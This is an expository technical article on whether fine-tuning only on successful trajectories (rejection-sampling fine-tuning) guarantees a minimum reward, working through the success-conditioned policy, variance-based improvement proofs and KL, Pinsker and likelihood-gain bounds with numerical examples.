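# Does fine-tuning only on successful trajectories guarantee a minimum reward?

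## The procedure and the argument for a guarantee

In filtered fine-tuning, a developer has a model try many problems, discards the attempts that fail some test, and trains a model to imitate the rest. The training step is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind used to teach chatbots to follow instructions. Practitioners usually call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls it success conditioning and treats it as one idea that several fields found under different names.

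The argument for a guarantee is that every example in the training set earned a high reward, so a model that imitates those examples should earn a high reward too, and perhaps never less than the worst of them. Whether this follows depends on what "never less" means and on several unstated conditions.

### One prompt, a hundred attempts

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into four stages: choose the prompts, sample completions from the starting model, select the best ones, and fine-tune on the selection. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The developer samples 100 answers, with enough randomness that they differ. A short script compares each final number with 408, and 40 answers match. Of those, say 30 calculate 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 and 10 calculate 24 × 10 + 24 × 7. The other 60 answers contain an error. The developer discards them and fine-tunes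 the model on the 40 correct answers, which adjusts its parameters to make those answers more probable.

Real pipelines do this over thousands of prompts, with pass rates not far from the one in the invented example. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about weather data, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts and 55.0% of a 27-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full credit and used the required tool. The developers then kept at most two attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, fewer turns and shorter responses.

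A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens and whose situation is the text so far. A trajectory τ is one complete attempt, including the prompt or starting state and every action and observation up to the end. For the arithmetic prompt, the trajectory is the question and the written answer. For a coding agent, it includes dozens of commands and the computer's output after each.

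The reward R(τ) is the attempt's score, here 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The filter F(τ) is 1 if the trajectory is kept and 0 if it is discarded. In the arithmetic example the two are equal. They are also equal in *Marathoner* (2026), where an attempt at a software task gets a reward of 1 only if the result passes every unit test. When rewards can take values between 0 and 1, the filter is usually a threshold. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for instance, an answer must reach a minimum reward that varies by task.

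Call the policy that generated the attempts the starting policy, π₀, and write P₀(τ) for the probability that it produces trajectory τ. The fraction of its trajectories that pass is the starting success rate, c, which is 0.4 here. If the developer could sample forever, the kept trajectories would follow the distribution

P₊(τ) = P₀(τ) · F(τ) / c.

The probability of the first method of multiplying rises from 0.30 to 0.75, that of the second rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and that of every wrong answer falls to zero. The two correct methods keep their three-to-one ratio. Filtering shrinks the distribution's support, which is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability, and cannot add any outcome that π₀ would never have produced.

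Fine-tuning fits the model to P₊ by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the kept data most probable. The log-probability of a written answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this amounts to next-token prediction. The loss covers only the tokens the model generates. *ActICL* (2026), whose agents gather images and text before answering, uses prompts and tool outputs as context but computes no loss on them.

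Maximum likelihood is the same thing as minimizing cross-entropy, the average of −log Q(τ) over the data, where Q is the trained model's distribution. Cross-entropy cannot reach zero if the data vary, because no model can predict which of two correct methods comes next. The part that training can remove is the KL divergence,

KL(P₊ ‖ Q) = Σ P₊(τ) · log( P₊(τ) / Q(τ) ),

the extra log-loss from predicting with Q when the data come from P₊. It is zero only if the two agree. If each method of multiplying counts as a single trajectory, the starting model's cross-entropy on the kept answers is 1.479 nats (units of natural logarithm). Unavoidable variation accounts for 0.562 of that. The other 0.916 is KL divergence, and it equals ln(1/0.4), the log of one over the success rate.

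The target of fine-tuning is the success-conditioned policy, π₊, at which the KL divergence is zero. π₊ chooses each action with the probability that π₀ chose it in the same situation on successful trajectories.

The model being trained does not have to be π₀. In *Interlock* (2026), each model makes its own attempts and learns from the accepted ones. *Marathoner* instead trains a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 40,820 successful trajectories from a much larger one, Kimi K3. The mathematics of P₊ is the same in both cases, but in the second, π₀ is the larger model. A guarantee that the trained policy is no worse than π₀ would then require the small model to do at least as well as the large one, which is a demanding standard.

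### Where the method comes from

The idea is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a procedure that Hinton had proposed in 1989. By mapping it onto expectation-maximization, a statistical algorithm from 1977, they proved that under certain conditions it is guaranteed to raise the average reward, even when it changes the parameters a great deal. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, extended the approach to simulated robot arms. Their algorithm weights each action the robot tried by its reward, transformed to be positive, then fits the policy to the weighted actions by maximum likelihood and repeats. If the weights can only be 0 or 1, failures have no effect on the fit, and the fitting step is filtered fine-tuning. Qin and Springenberg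 (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, trace this line of work through to language models.

Lambert counts OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models among the early users of the method in language-model post-training, and describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field. It is used at different points in training. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* places it between two stages of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). *K2-Horizon* (2026) first trains on all trajectories, right and wrong, then replays only the correct ones at the end, while the learning rate falls.

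### Three things a floor can mean

People who say that filtered fine-tuning guarantees a minimum reward may have any of three claims in mind:

- (a) No trajectory that the trained policy produces ever scores below the filter's threshold.
- (b) The trained policy's expected reward, its average over many attempts, stays above a stated number.
- (c) The trained policy's expected reward is no lower than the starting policy's.

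Claim (a) is a support restriction, meaning that the trained policy gives zero probability to every trajectory that would fail the filter. Claim (b) is a reward floor in the strict sense. Claim (c) is a comparison with the starting policy, and it becomes a reward floor once someone has measured the starting policy's expected reward. In the arithmetic example, that floor would be an expected reward of 0.4.

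Two lines are enough to separate them:

Starting policy: right 40% of the time, wrong 60%; expected reward 0.40.
Trained policy: right 90% of the time, wrong 10%; expected reward 0.90.

Expected reward is at least 0.8, and the trained policy is better than the starting one. But one attempt in ten still scores zero, so the support restriction fails. That may be fine for a homework helper, but for an agent with permission to delete files, the failures matter more than the average.

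The support restriction implies a reward floor, since an average cannot be lower than the lowest score. It does not by itself imply (c), because a policy that always scores 0.5 meets a threshold of 0.5 but is worse than a starting policy that averaged 0.7. With pass/fail rewards, the restriction does imply (c), because a policy that never fails has an expected reward of 1.

Papers that prove such results treat (b) and (c) separately. For example, *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) states them as separate corollaries, though for a different technique, which filters tokens as the model writes and leaves its parameters unchanged. One corollary is that expected safety on every prompt is at least the base model's. The other, called the "safety floor", is that expected safety stays at or above a chosen threshold at every point the filtered model can reach.

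Measurements already rule out (a) as a general description of trained models. In JetBrains Research's *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter coding model fine-tuned on 5,000 trajectories, all successful, solved 30.9% of 500 real software issues, up from 7.0% before. It still failed on more than two-thirds of them. Most of the improvement did not depend on filtering for success. The same model trained on 5,000 failed runs reached 27.7%, because the runs came from a stronger teacher and even the failures were worth imitating.

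### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from good data to good behavior appears in technical work. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends learning only from full trajectories whose cost is within a safety limit, on the ground that "supervision remains within the feasible region throughout training". Read strictly, that is a statement about the training data, and a conclusion about how the trained policy behaves requires five premises.

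1. The outcome depends only on the policy's actions. The same actions on the same prompt must always bring the same observations and the same reward. Writing an answer to an arithmetic question meets this condition, since each token simply joins the text and the answer key does not change. An agent that uses a website or a flaky test suite may not meet it. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the barest counterexample: there is a single available action, and it pays 1 with some small probability ε. Keep only the attempts that paid, and every training example has reward 1. The trained policy takes the only action there is and earns ε on average. Training covers the policy's own tokens and leaves out the environment's replies, so the model can copy what the successful attempts did but,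 in Russo's phrase, "cannot re-create the luck".

2. The model fits the filtered distribution exactly. The KL divergence from P₊ to the trained model has to be zero. A small value is not enough for the support restriction, as the policy that is wrong 10% of the time illustrates.

3. The sample represents that distribution. The 40 kept answers have to stand in for every correct answer π₀ could have given, in the right proportions. ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning* covers this premise and the previous one with the phrase "infinite training data and model capacity". Filtering works against it to some degree. Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that keeping the top fraction ρ of N trajectories leaves only ρN to learn from, so a stricter filter means a smaller sample.

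4. The prompts in use resemble the training prompts. This includes a condition that is easy to miss, namely that π₀ can sometimes succeed on them. A prompt that it fails 100 times out of 100 adds nothing to the training file, and if success there is impossible, π₊ is not even defined. (Russo assumes that success is possible from every situation, though perhaps with tiny probability.) The filter also changes the mix of prompts. One with 90 correct answers supplies nine times as many examples as one with 10, unless the developer caps the number per prompt, as in *Zephyrus-R1*.

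5. The filter measures the reward that matters. The script that looks for 408 will pass an answer in which two mistakes cancel. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, note that unit tests on a final patch do not register repeated tool calls, or bugs that a coding agent introduces and later repairs, so those habits pass into the training data. And the filter may itself be a fallible model. *Interlock*'s developers use a judging agent that inspects files, runs its own checks and returns a verdict on each criterion.

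If all five assumptions hold, the guarantee follows. Exact fit to a representative sample makes the trained policy equal to π₊. Because outcomes depend only on actions, running π₊ reproduces the distribution P₊, in which every trajectory that fails the filter has probability zero. The same is true in actual use because the prompts are similar to those in training, and every trajectory that passes earns the reward because the filter is accurate. The support restriction (a) therefore holds, and a reward floor (b) at the threshold follows from it. So does (c), because P₊ is what remains of π₀'s attempts after the lowest-scoring ones are removed, which cannot lower the average. For example, a model that got 17 × 24 right 40 times in 100 before training would now get it right every time.

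No one sees that happen across a whole benchmark, so in practice at least one premise is false. But not every premise is necessary for all three claims. Chance in the environment alone can break the support restriction, as the one-action example shows, but (c) still holds. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes cannot lower the success rate, even when outcomes are partly luck.

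## What exact imitation of successes guarantees

Suppose the developer has unlimited data, the model fits it perfectly, the prompts in use match those in training, and the filter makes no mistakes. The trained policy is then exactly π₊. Of the five premises, only the one about chance is still in question, and it determines which of claims (a), (b) and (c) hold.

### The formula for π₊

The value of a situation s, written V(s), is the probability that the starting policy π₀ succeeds from s. Q(s, a) is the probability that π₀ succeeds if it takes action a in s and then chooses its later actions as usual. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π₀ might choose. At the start of an attempt, V(s) equals π₀'s success rate on the prompt.

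π₊(a | s) is the probability that π₀ took action a in s, given that the attempt succeeded. Bayes' rule converts this into quantities that run the other way, from actions to success:

π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Exact imitation of successes scales each action's probability in proportion to its success rate, so actions that lead to success more often than average become more probable, and actions that never lead to success get probability zero.

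In the earlier example of 100 attempts at 17 × 24, 50 might begin with 17 × 20 and 50 with 24 × 10. If 30 of the first group and 10 of the second end correctly, Q is 0.6 for the first opening and 0.2 for the second, and V is 0.4. The formula then gives π₊ a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75 of opening with 17 × 20, which is that opening's share of the kept answers (30 of 40).

### When actions alone decide the outcome

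In text generation with a fixed answer key, each token fully determines the next situation, so Q(s, a) is the same number as V there. To get the probability that π₊ writes a whole answer, multiply the formula over all its tokens. Each V in a numerator cancels the V in the next denominator, and what remains is

P₀(τ) · R(τ) / c,

which is P₊, the distribution of the kept answers to that prompt.

So π₊ always succeeds on any prompt where π₀ ever succeeds, even if π₀ does so only once in a million attempts, and all three claims hold. Random sampling of tokens does not change this, because that randomness is part of the policy and the formula has already adjusted it.

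The guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumption of perfect fit. On the one-in-a-million prompt, π₊ never writes a token that makes a correct answer impossible, so a network that could do the same would have learned to solve the problem.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) extend this result in *You Can't Count on Luck*. They prove that a policy that imitates the trajectories reaching some goal will reach it every time if and only if the environment's responses to each action have the same probabilities in those trajectories as they do in general. Text generation meets this condition because the environment's responses are deterministic. An agent browsing pages with random advertisements also meets it, provided the advertisements don't affect success. A dice game does not, because the winning games contain more good rolls than the dice normally give.

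### When luck plays a part

Suppose an agent has to download a file from one of two servers. Server A responds 80% of the time and server B 20% of the time, whatever the agent does. The starting policy picks each server half the time, so it succeeds in half of its attempts.

Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 go to A and 400 of those succeed; 500 go to B and 100 succeed. The developer keeps 500 trajectories, every one of them with reward 1. Since 80% of them used server A, π₊ picks A with probability 0.8. Its success rate is

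0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The support restriction does not hold, because 32% of the trained policy's attempts earn nothing, although every training example earned a reward. The trained policy still outperforms the starting policy, with an average reward of 0.68 compared with 0.5. A floor on average reward also still holds, but it is the starting policy's 0.5, well below the filter's threshold of 1.

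Server B responds every time in the training file but only 20% of the time in use, because training copies only the choice of server. Paster and colleagues point out that no policy could produce such a set of trajectories in the real environment. They measured the effect in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a player wins by building a tile worth 128 and chance decides which tiles appear. A model trained to predict moves from the desired result won at most 57% of its games when asked for a win. Their own method, which separates the player's choices from the luck of the tiles, reached 81%. Training the first model on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% of them made no difference, so a shortage of examples was not the cause of its lower win rate.

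Exact imitation of the successes does not make the trained policy worse than the starting one, even when luck affects the outcomes, because the discarded failures still affect the training data. Server B's 400 failures are missing from the file, so B supplies only a fifth of the examples. The proof in ml-notes began as an attempt to show the opposite, on the intuition that training only on successes would credit the model's actions with outcomes the environment caused.

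The proof for a single decision takes a few lines. Let X be the success rate of whichever action π₀ happens to choose: 0.8 half the time and 0.2 half the time in the example. The average of X, written E[X], is the starting policy's success rate V. π₊ picks each action with probability π₀(a) · Q(a) / V and then succeeds with probability Q(a), so its success rate is

Σ π₀(a) · Q(a)² / V = E[X²] / E[X].

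The variance of X is E[X²] − E[X]², and a variance cannot be negative. Therefore E[X²] is at least E[X]², and dividing both sides by E[X] gives

E[X²] / E[X] ≥ E[X].

The left side is π₊'s success rate and the right side is π₀'s. The gain is exactly Var(X) / E[X]. For the two servers, the gain is 0.09 / 0.5 = 0.18, which raises the success rate from 0.50 to 0.68. The gain is zero only when all the actions π₀ takes are equally likely to succeed.

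### From one decision to many

Long tasks are harder to analyze because Q(s, a) is defined for an agent that returns to π₀ after taking action a. π₊ also changes every later decision, so it may spend its time in situations that π₀ seldom reached. The policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, handles this by switching from π₀ to π₊ one decision at a time.

Suppose an agent follows π₀ throughout, and we replace π₀ with π₊ one decision at a time. When π₊ makes the first decision and π₀ makes the rest, the success rate does not fall, by the variance argument. When π₊ makes the second decision as well, the agent still reaches that decision in the same situations with the same probabilities, and in each of them the variance argument applies again. Repeating this to the end of the task gives an agent that follows π₊ throughout and succeeds at least as often as π₀.

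The inequality holds in every situation separately, so claim (c) holds for each prompt. Exact imitation of successes therefore cannot improve performance on easy prompts while reducing it on hard ones. The mix of prompts in the training file also doesn't matter under this idealization, because π₊ for a given prompt is the same whether the file contains 9 answers to it or 90.

Later decisions can matter much more than the first. In the multiplication example, sampling only the opening from π₊ raises the success rate from 0.4 to 0.5 (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2). Sampling every token from π₊ raises it to 1.

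### How large the gain is

Russo found that three quantities, which seem to measure different things, are equal in every situation. Here they are with their values for the two servers:

- Relative advantage is the proportional rise in the success rate when π₊ makes one decision and π₀ makes all the later ones. The rate goes from 0.50 to 0.68, a rise of 0.36.
- The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the sum over actions of (π₊(a | s) − π₀(a | s))² / π₀(a | s), which is 0.3² / 0.5 + 0.3² / 0.5 = 0.36.
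- Action-influence measures how much the choice of action matters. It is the variance of Q(s, a) over the starting policy's choices, divided by V(s)². That is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

Dividing the formula for π₊ by π₀ gives π₊ / π₀ = Q / V, so if an action succeeds 60% more often than average, π₊ makes it 60% more probable than π₀ does. The three quantities are equal because each is the average, over the actions π₀ takes, of the square of this percentage difference.

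The total gain over a whole task is the sum of V(s) times action-influence across situations, with each situation weighted by how often π₊ visits it. In the arithmetic example, we can treat everything after the opening as one further decision, to get the answer right or wrong. The choice of opening then contributes 0.1, and the rest of the answer contributes 0.3 through the first method and 0.2 through the second. The total gain of 0.6 raises the success rate from 0.4 to 1.

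Russo uses the identity to interpret the procedure as a trust-region method. Such methods estimate, from the current policy's data, how much a change would help, and then look for the best change within a limited distance, since the estimate becomes unreliable further away. In a well-known example, Trust Region Policy Optimization, the developer sets the limit and measures distance by KL divergence. Filtered fine-tuning involves no explicit limit. Yet π₊ turns out to be the exact solution of a trust-region problem in which χ² divergence measures the distance and the action-influence in the data sets the limit. (Both are totals over situations, weighted by how often successful trajectories visit them.)

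The χ² divergence divides by π₀(a | s), so it grows much more when a policy promotes a rare action than when it drops a common one. Within a fixed χ² limit, an action with small probability δ under π₀ can rise to a probability of roughly √δ. A limit on the KL divergence from π₀ would let it rise to roughly 1 / log(1/δ). If π₀ takes the action once in 10,000 attempts, these probabilities are about 1% and 11%, ignoring constants.

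Russo therefore describes the method as conservative. That is right when actions differ little in their success rates, but the limit does not always keep π₊ close to π₀. If a whole answer counts as one action and is either right or wrong, its action-influence is (1 − V) / V, where V is the success rate. At a success rate of one in a million, the action-influence is 999,999, and the limit allows π₊ to drop almost everything π₀ does.

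Conservatism shows most clearly in Russo's example of two slot-machine arms that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The starting policy pulls them equally often and succeeds half the time. π₊ pulls the better arm with probability 0.505, and its success rate is

0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005.

The procedure gains 0.00005, which is 1% of the 0.005 gain from always pulling the better arm, even though unlimited data would make it obvious which arm is better. Action-influence is 0.0001 here, and the policy hardly changes.

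As a check, a developer can compute the χ² divergence by querying the old and new models along the successful trajectories it already has, without running or grading new attempts. If the divergence is close to zero, so is the first-order gain. A large divergence is weaker evidence of a gain, because the identity applies only to π₊, and a badly fitted model can differ greatly from the old one without being better.

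### The objection from mixed tasks

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict all this. It contains proofs that a policy trained on its own successes can keep getting worse with each round, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit.

The method they study differs from filtered fine-tuning in one respect, which is that it discards no attempts. A robot tries to reach various goals, and the developer labels each attempt with the goal the robot reached, even if it was aiming for another. A failed attempt at one goal therefore becomes a successful example of reaching a different one. A single model then learns which actions go with which result.

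Relabeling attempts by their outcome and pooling them across tasks can lower the success rate. Suppose an agent is asked to reach the left room or the right room equally often. Door A leads to the left room 60% of the time and to the right room 40% of the time, and door B does the reverse. When asked for the left room, the agent picks door A 90% of the time, so its success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. It does equally well when asked for the right room. In the pooled data, both doors appear equally often, and only 60% of the attempts that ended in the left room used door A. A policy that imitates those attempts picks door A 60% of the time, so its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, because relabeling discards the agent's stronger preference for the better door in each task.

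Eysenbach and colleagues explain this by splitting the update into two steps. The first averages the policies for all the tasks, and the second reweights the average by Q. They prove that the reweighting never lowers performance, but the averaging can. In their two-task example, the two steps together lower performance by about 13%. They also tested the method on a small navigation problem in which the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other. The agent learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but failed to learn one to the rare goal.

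How much this matters depends on the data. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, a correction that undoes the averaging improved results by a median of 3%. The improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals.

Filtered fine-tuning, as usually practiced, avoids the averaging step because the prompt is part of the situation and the filter counts an answer as a success only on the problem that prompted it. In the two-door example, the developer would keep only the attempts that reached the requested room. About 93% of the kept attempts at the left room used door A, and imitating the kept attempts would raise the success rate slightly, from 0.58 to 0.586. Eysenbach and colleagues make the same point about their own method, which involves no averaging and regains the guarantee when there is a single desired outcome and the data were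 collected in pursuit of it.

The objection does apply to a pipeline that rewrites questions to fit wrong answers. A milder version applies when several models contribute attempts at the same prompt. π₀ is then the mixture of those models, so by claim (c) π₊ is no worse than their average, but it may be worse than the best of them.

### No worse, but rarely the best

The word "suboptimal" in that title is accurate even where the guarantee holds. In the two-server example, π₊ succeeds 68% of the time, while always choosing server A would succeed 80% of the time. π₊ still chooses server B some of the time because B sometimes works.

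Several well-known criticisms of imitating successes compare it with the best possible policy. Paster and colleagues give the example of a gambler with three options, one of which always pays 1 while the other two lose money on average. The data come from choosing at random. A policy that imitates the attempts that paid exactly 1 takes the safe option two-thirds of the time and otherwise makes a bet that loses 2.5 on average, so it averages −0.17 overall. That is poor when the safe option always pays 1, but it is still better than the random policy that collected the data, which averages below −0.5.

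This example has rewards other than 0 and 1, so the improvement is not automatic. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) extends the guarantee to any rewards between 0 and 1, arriving at any point in the task, provided that the update weights each action by its expected total reward. A filter that keeps everything above a threshold does not weight actions this way and can make a policy worse.

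*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training a language model only on positive examples encourages it to stay close to the policy that generated them, which limits how much it can improve before the developer has to sample again. Brun and Sun prove that repeated sampling with exact updates eventually approaches the best result possible using only actions π₀ already takes. If π₀ never tries a third server that always responds, no number of exact updates will make the agent try it, because each update multiplies Q for that server by zero.

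## Imperfect fit: how training loss translates into a floor

No language model reproduces π₊ exactly. At each step the trained policy, written π̂, gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π̂(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b).

An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, including tokens that make a correct answer impossible. The support restriction, claim (a), therefore fails for every model of this kind, however long it trains. (Rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero, and some samplers cut off the least likely tokens, but neither depends on whether a token leads to a wrong answer.)

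The small probabilities left on wrong tokens can add up. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the right one always scores 20 points above the rest. Each wrong token has a probability of about two in a billion, but together they have about one in 5,000. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one stray token is about 19%. Many stray tokens are harmless because an answer can recover from an odd word. Average reward can still have a floor, and its height depends on how closely the model fits the training data.

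### A floor from the KL divergence

Take a single prompt and a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Let P̂(τ) be the probability that π̂ writes the answer τ. The success rate of π̂ is the sum of P̂(τ) over all correct answers, and it is at least the sum over the correct answers that π₀ can produce:

success rate ≥ Σ P₊(τ) · ( P̂(τ) / P₊(τ) ).

The right side is an average of ratios, weighted by P₊. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

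log(success rate) ≥ Σ P₊(τ) · log( P̂(τ) / P₊(τ) ) = −KL(P₊ ‖ P̂).

In text generation, P₊ is also the distribution of answers that π₊ writes. Taking exponentials gives

success rate ≥ exp(−KL(π₊ ‖ π̂)),

where the divergence covers the whole answer.

The KL divergence alone can't guarantee a higher floor, because some models' success rates exactly equal this one. If a model answers 17 × 24 correctly 90% of the time and keeps the two correct methods in their three-to-one ratio, its KL divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, and the floor is 0.9. Other models do much better than their floor. A model that uses the first method 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time is never wrong, but its KL divergence is 0.60 and its floor is only 0.55. The log-loss penalizes it for rarely using the second method, even though this doesn't affect its success rate.

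At a fixed excess loss per token, the floor falls exponentially with the length of the answer. The KL divergence for an answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, each averaged over the text that might precede it. An excess loss of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, which gives a floor of exp(−1), or 0.37. The floor would be 0.90 for 100 tokens and 0.00005 for 10,000 tokens. A floor of 0.9 on a 1,000-token answer requires an excess loss of about 0.0001 nats per token.

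These figures are floors, not predictions, because a model can incur a nat of loss over a long answer through harmless differences in wording. But a developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the differences are harmless, so for a coding agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens, this floor will usually be too low to be useful.

### Russo's square-root bound

Russo gives a different bound. Let Δ be the amount by which the trained policy's cross-entropy on successful trajectories exceeds that of π₊. Then the success rates of π̂ and π₊ differ by at most

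√(MΔ/2),

where M corrects for situations that are more common in use than in the successful data. The proof converts Δ into a KL divergence and then applies Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two distributions with a given KL divergence can disagree about the probability of any event.

For text generation with one prompt, M is 1 and Δ is the same KL divergence as before. At Δ = 0.02, the error term is √0.01, or 0.1, so the success rate is at least 0.90. The exponential floor is exp(−0.02), or about 0.98.

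| Excess loss per answer (nats) | Exponential floor | Russo's floor, with M = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0 |

The exponential floor is higher because its proof uses the fact that π₊ never fails here, while Pinsker's inequality covers every possible event. But Russo's bound applies directly when luck affects the outcome. In the two-server example, π₊ succeeds 68% of the time, so a policy with Δ = 0.02 succeeds at least 58% of the time.

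Russo's main text defines M as the frequency of a situation in the successful data divided by its frequency under π₊, but the proof requires the inverse. Russo also sets M to 1 for all text generation, which is right for one prompt, or for several with equal success rates. When success rates differ, filtering makes hard prompts rarer in the data than in use. If two equally common prompts have success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the hard one makes up a tenth of the successes but half of the prompts in use, so M is 5. The error term at Δ = 0.02 then grows from 0.10 to 0.22. A developer can bring M back to 1 by keeping the same number of randomly chosen successes for each prompt.

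### A lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective

Both bounds are hard to use in practice because a training curve doesn't show the KL divergence. The measured cross-entropy also includes the unavoidable variation among correct answers, and the size of that variation is unknown. A third approach avoids this problem by comparing π̂ with the starting policy.

It comes from a result by Qin and Springenberg, who show that filtered fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning. That objective, J, is the policy's expected reward, which for pass/fail rewards is its success rate. Their derivation first rewrites J as an average over the starting policy's trajectories, a step known as importance sampling:

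J = E over π₀ of [ ( P̂(τ) / P₀(τ) ) · R(τ) ].

The ratio corrects for the fact that π₀ and π̂ produce the same trajectory with different probabilities. Next comes an elementary inequality, x ≥ 1 + log x, which holds for every positive x. Applying it to the ratio gives

J ≥ E over π₀ of [ ( 1 + log( P̂(τ) / P₀(τ) ) ) · R(τ) ].

Since R is 1 on a fraction c of the trajectories and 0 on the rest, the right side is c times an average over successes:

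J ≥ c(1 + δ), where δ = E over P₊ of [ log P̂(τ) − log P₀(τ) ].

The likelihood gain δ is the average rise, in nats, in the log-probability of a successful trajectory. Fine-tuning can change only the P̂ term. Filtered fine-tuning raises the average of log P̂(τ) over successful trajectories, so it also raises this lower bound on J.

Qin and Springenberg leave the constant terms out of their main text and keep them in an appendix. Without the constants, the inequality becomes "J is at least c times the average log-probability of the successes", which *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states as a proposition. Because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, the proposition guarantees only that the success rate is at least zero or some negative number, which is true of any policy and so gives no useful floor. The constants can be left out when choosing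 parameters, because they don't change which parameters are best.

Even with the constants restored, the bound is informative only near the start of training. At the start, δ is 0 and the bound equals the success rate, c. The bound and the success rate also have the same slope there. Russo proves that the first gradient step of filtered fine-tuning points in the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic algorithm for raising expected reward directly. The bound loosens as π̂ moves away from π₀.

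Suppose the starting policy succeeds on a prompt once in 100 attempts and training then fits π₊ perfectly. The probability of each correct answer has risen by a factor of 100, so δ is ln 100, or 4.6. The bound certifies a success rate of

0.01 × (1 + 4.6) = 0.056,

when the true success rate is 1. The inequality has replaced a ratio of 100 with 1 + ln 100, which is 5.6.

### A floor from the likelihood gain

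Jensen's inequality does better from the same starting point. Dividing J by c turns it into an average over successes, and the average of the ratios is at least the exponential of their average logarithm:

J / c ≥ E over P₊ of [ P̂(τ) / P₀(τ) ] ≥ exp(δ).

Therefore

J ≥ c · exp(δ).

This floor is never lower than c(1 + δ), because exp(δ) is at least 1 + δ. With c = 0.4 and δ = 0.5, it is 0.66 instead of 0.60. For the prompt with one success in 100, a perfect fit now gives a floor of 1. Qin and Springenberg assume that π̂ produces only trajectories that π₀ could also produce, but the floor holds without this assumption because any new successes would only add to J.

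For a single prompt and a written answer, c · exp(δ) equals the exponential KL floor. The starting policy's KL divergence from the successes is ln(1/c), which is 0.916 when c is 0.4, and training reduces it by δ. If δ is 0.5, the remaining divergence is 0.416 and the floor is exp(−0.416), or about 0.66. The c · exp(δ) form is useful because a developer can measure δ by scoring the same successes with the old and new models and averaging the difference, which cancels the unknown variation among correct answers.

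The environment's probabilities also cancel, so the floor holds even when outcomes are partly random. For an agent that imitates the successful two-server trajectories exactly, δ is 0.193 and the floor is 0.5 × exp(0.193), or 0.61. The agent's actual success rate is 0.68.

The formula also shows that claim (c) does not require a good fit, because J is at least c whenever δ is zero or more. The trained policy can be far from π₊ and still be no worse than the starting policy, as long as it gives the starting policy's successes a higher average log-probability than the starting policy did.

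That protection applies only to the average over all prompts. Exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate on any prompt, but imperfect imitation can. Suppose training raises the success rate on the easier of the two equally common prompts from 0.9 to 1 and lowers it on the harder one from 0.1 to 0.05, multiplying the probabilities of all correct answers to a given prompt by the same factor. Nine-tenths of the successes come from the easier prompt, so δ is about 0.025. The overall success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.525, even though the success rate on the harder prompt halves.

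Three conditions have to hold before a developer can use c · exp(δ) as a floor:

- The successes come from π₀, with the sampling settings used to measure c. If another model wrote them, P₀ has to be that model's probability, which the developer may not be able to compute.
- The developer keeps the successes in their natural proportions, or takes a random sample of them. Preferring shorter answers breaks this condition, as does keeping at most two per question.
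- The average for δ is over fresh successes. A model that has memorized its training answers can show an enormous gain on them.

The floor can be badly wrong if δ is not measured on successes in the proportions π₀ produces them, a condition that is easy to overlook. In the arithmetic example, π₀ uses the first correct method with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.1. Suppose the developer keeps only answers that use the second method, and training leaves the model using the first with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.2. The kept answers are now twice as probable, so δ appears to be ln 2 and the supposed floor is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, but the actual success rate has fallen from 0.4 to 0.25. Measured on successes in their original proportions, δ is −1.17 and the floor is 0.12, which is correct but unhelpful.

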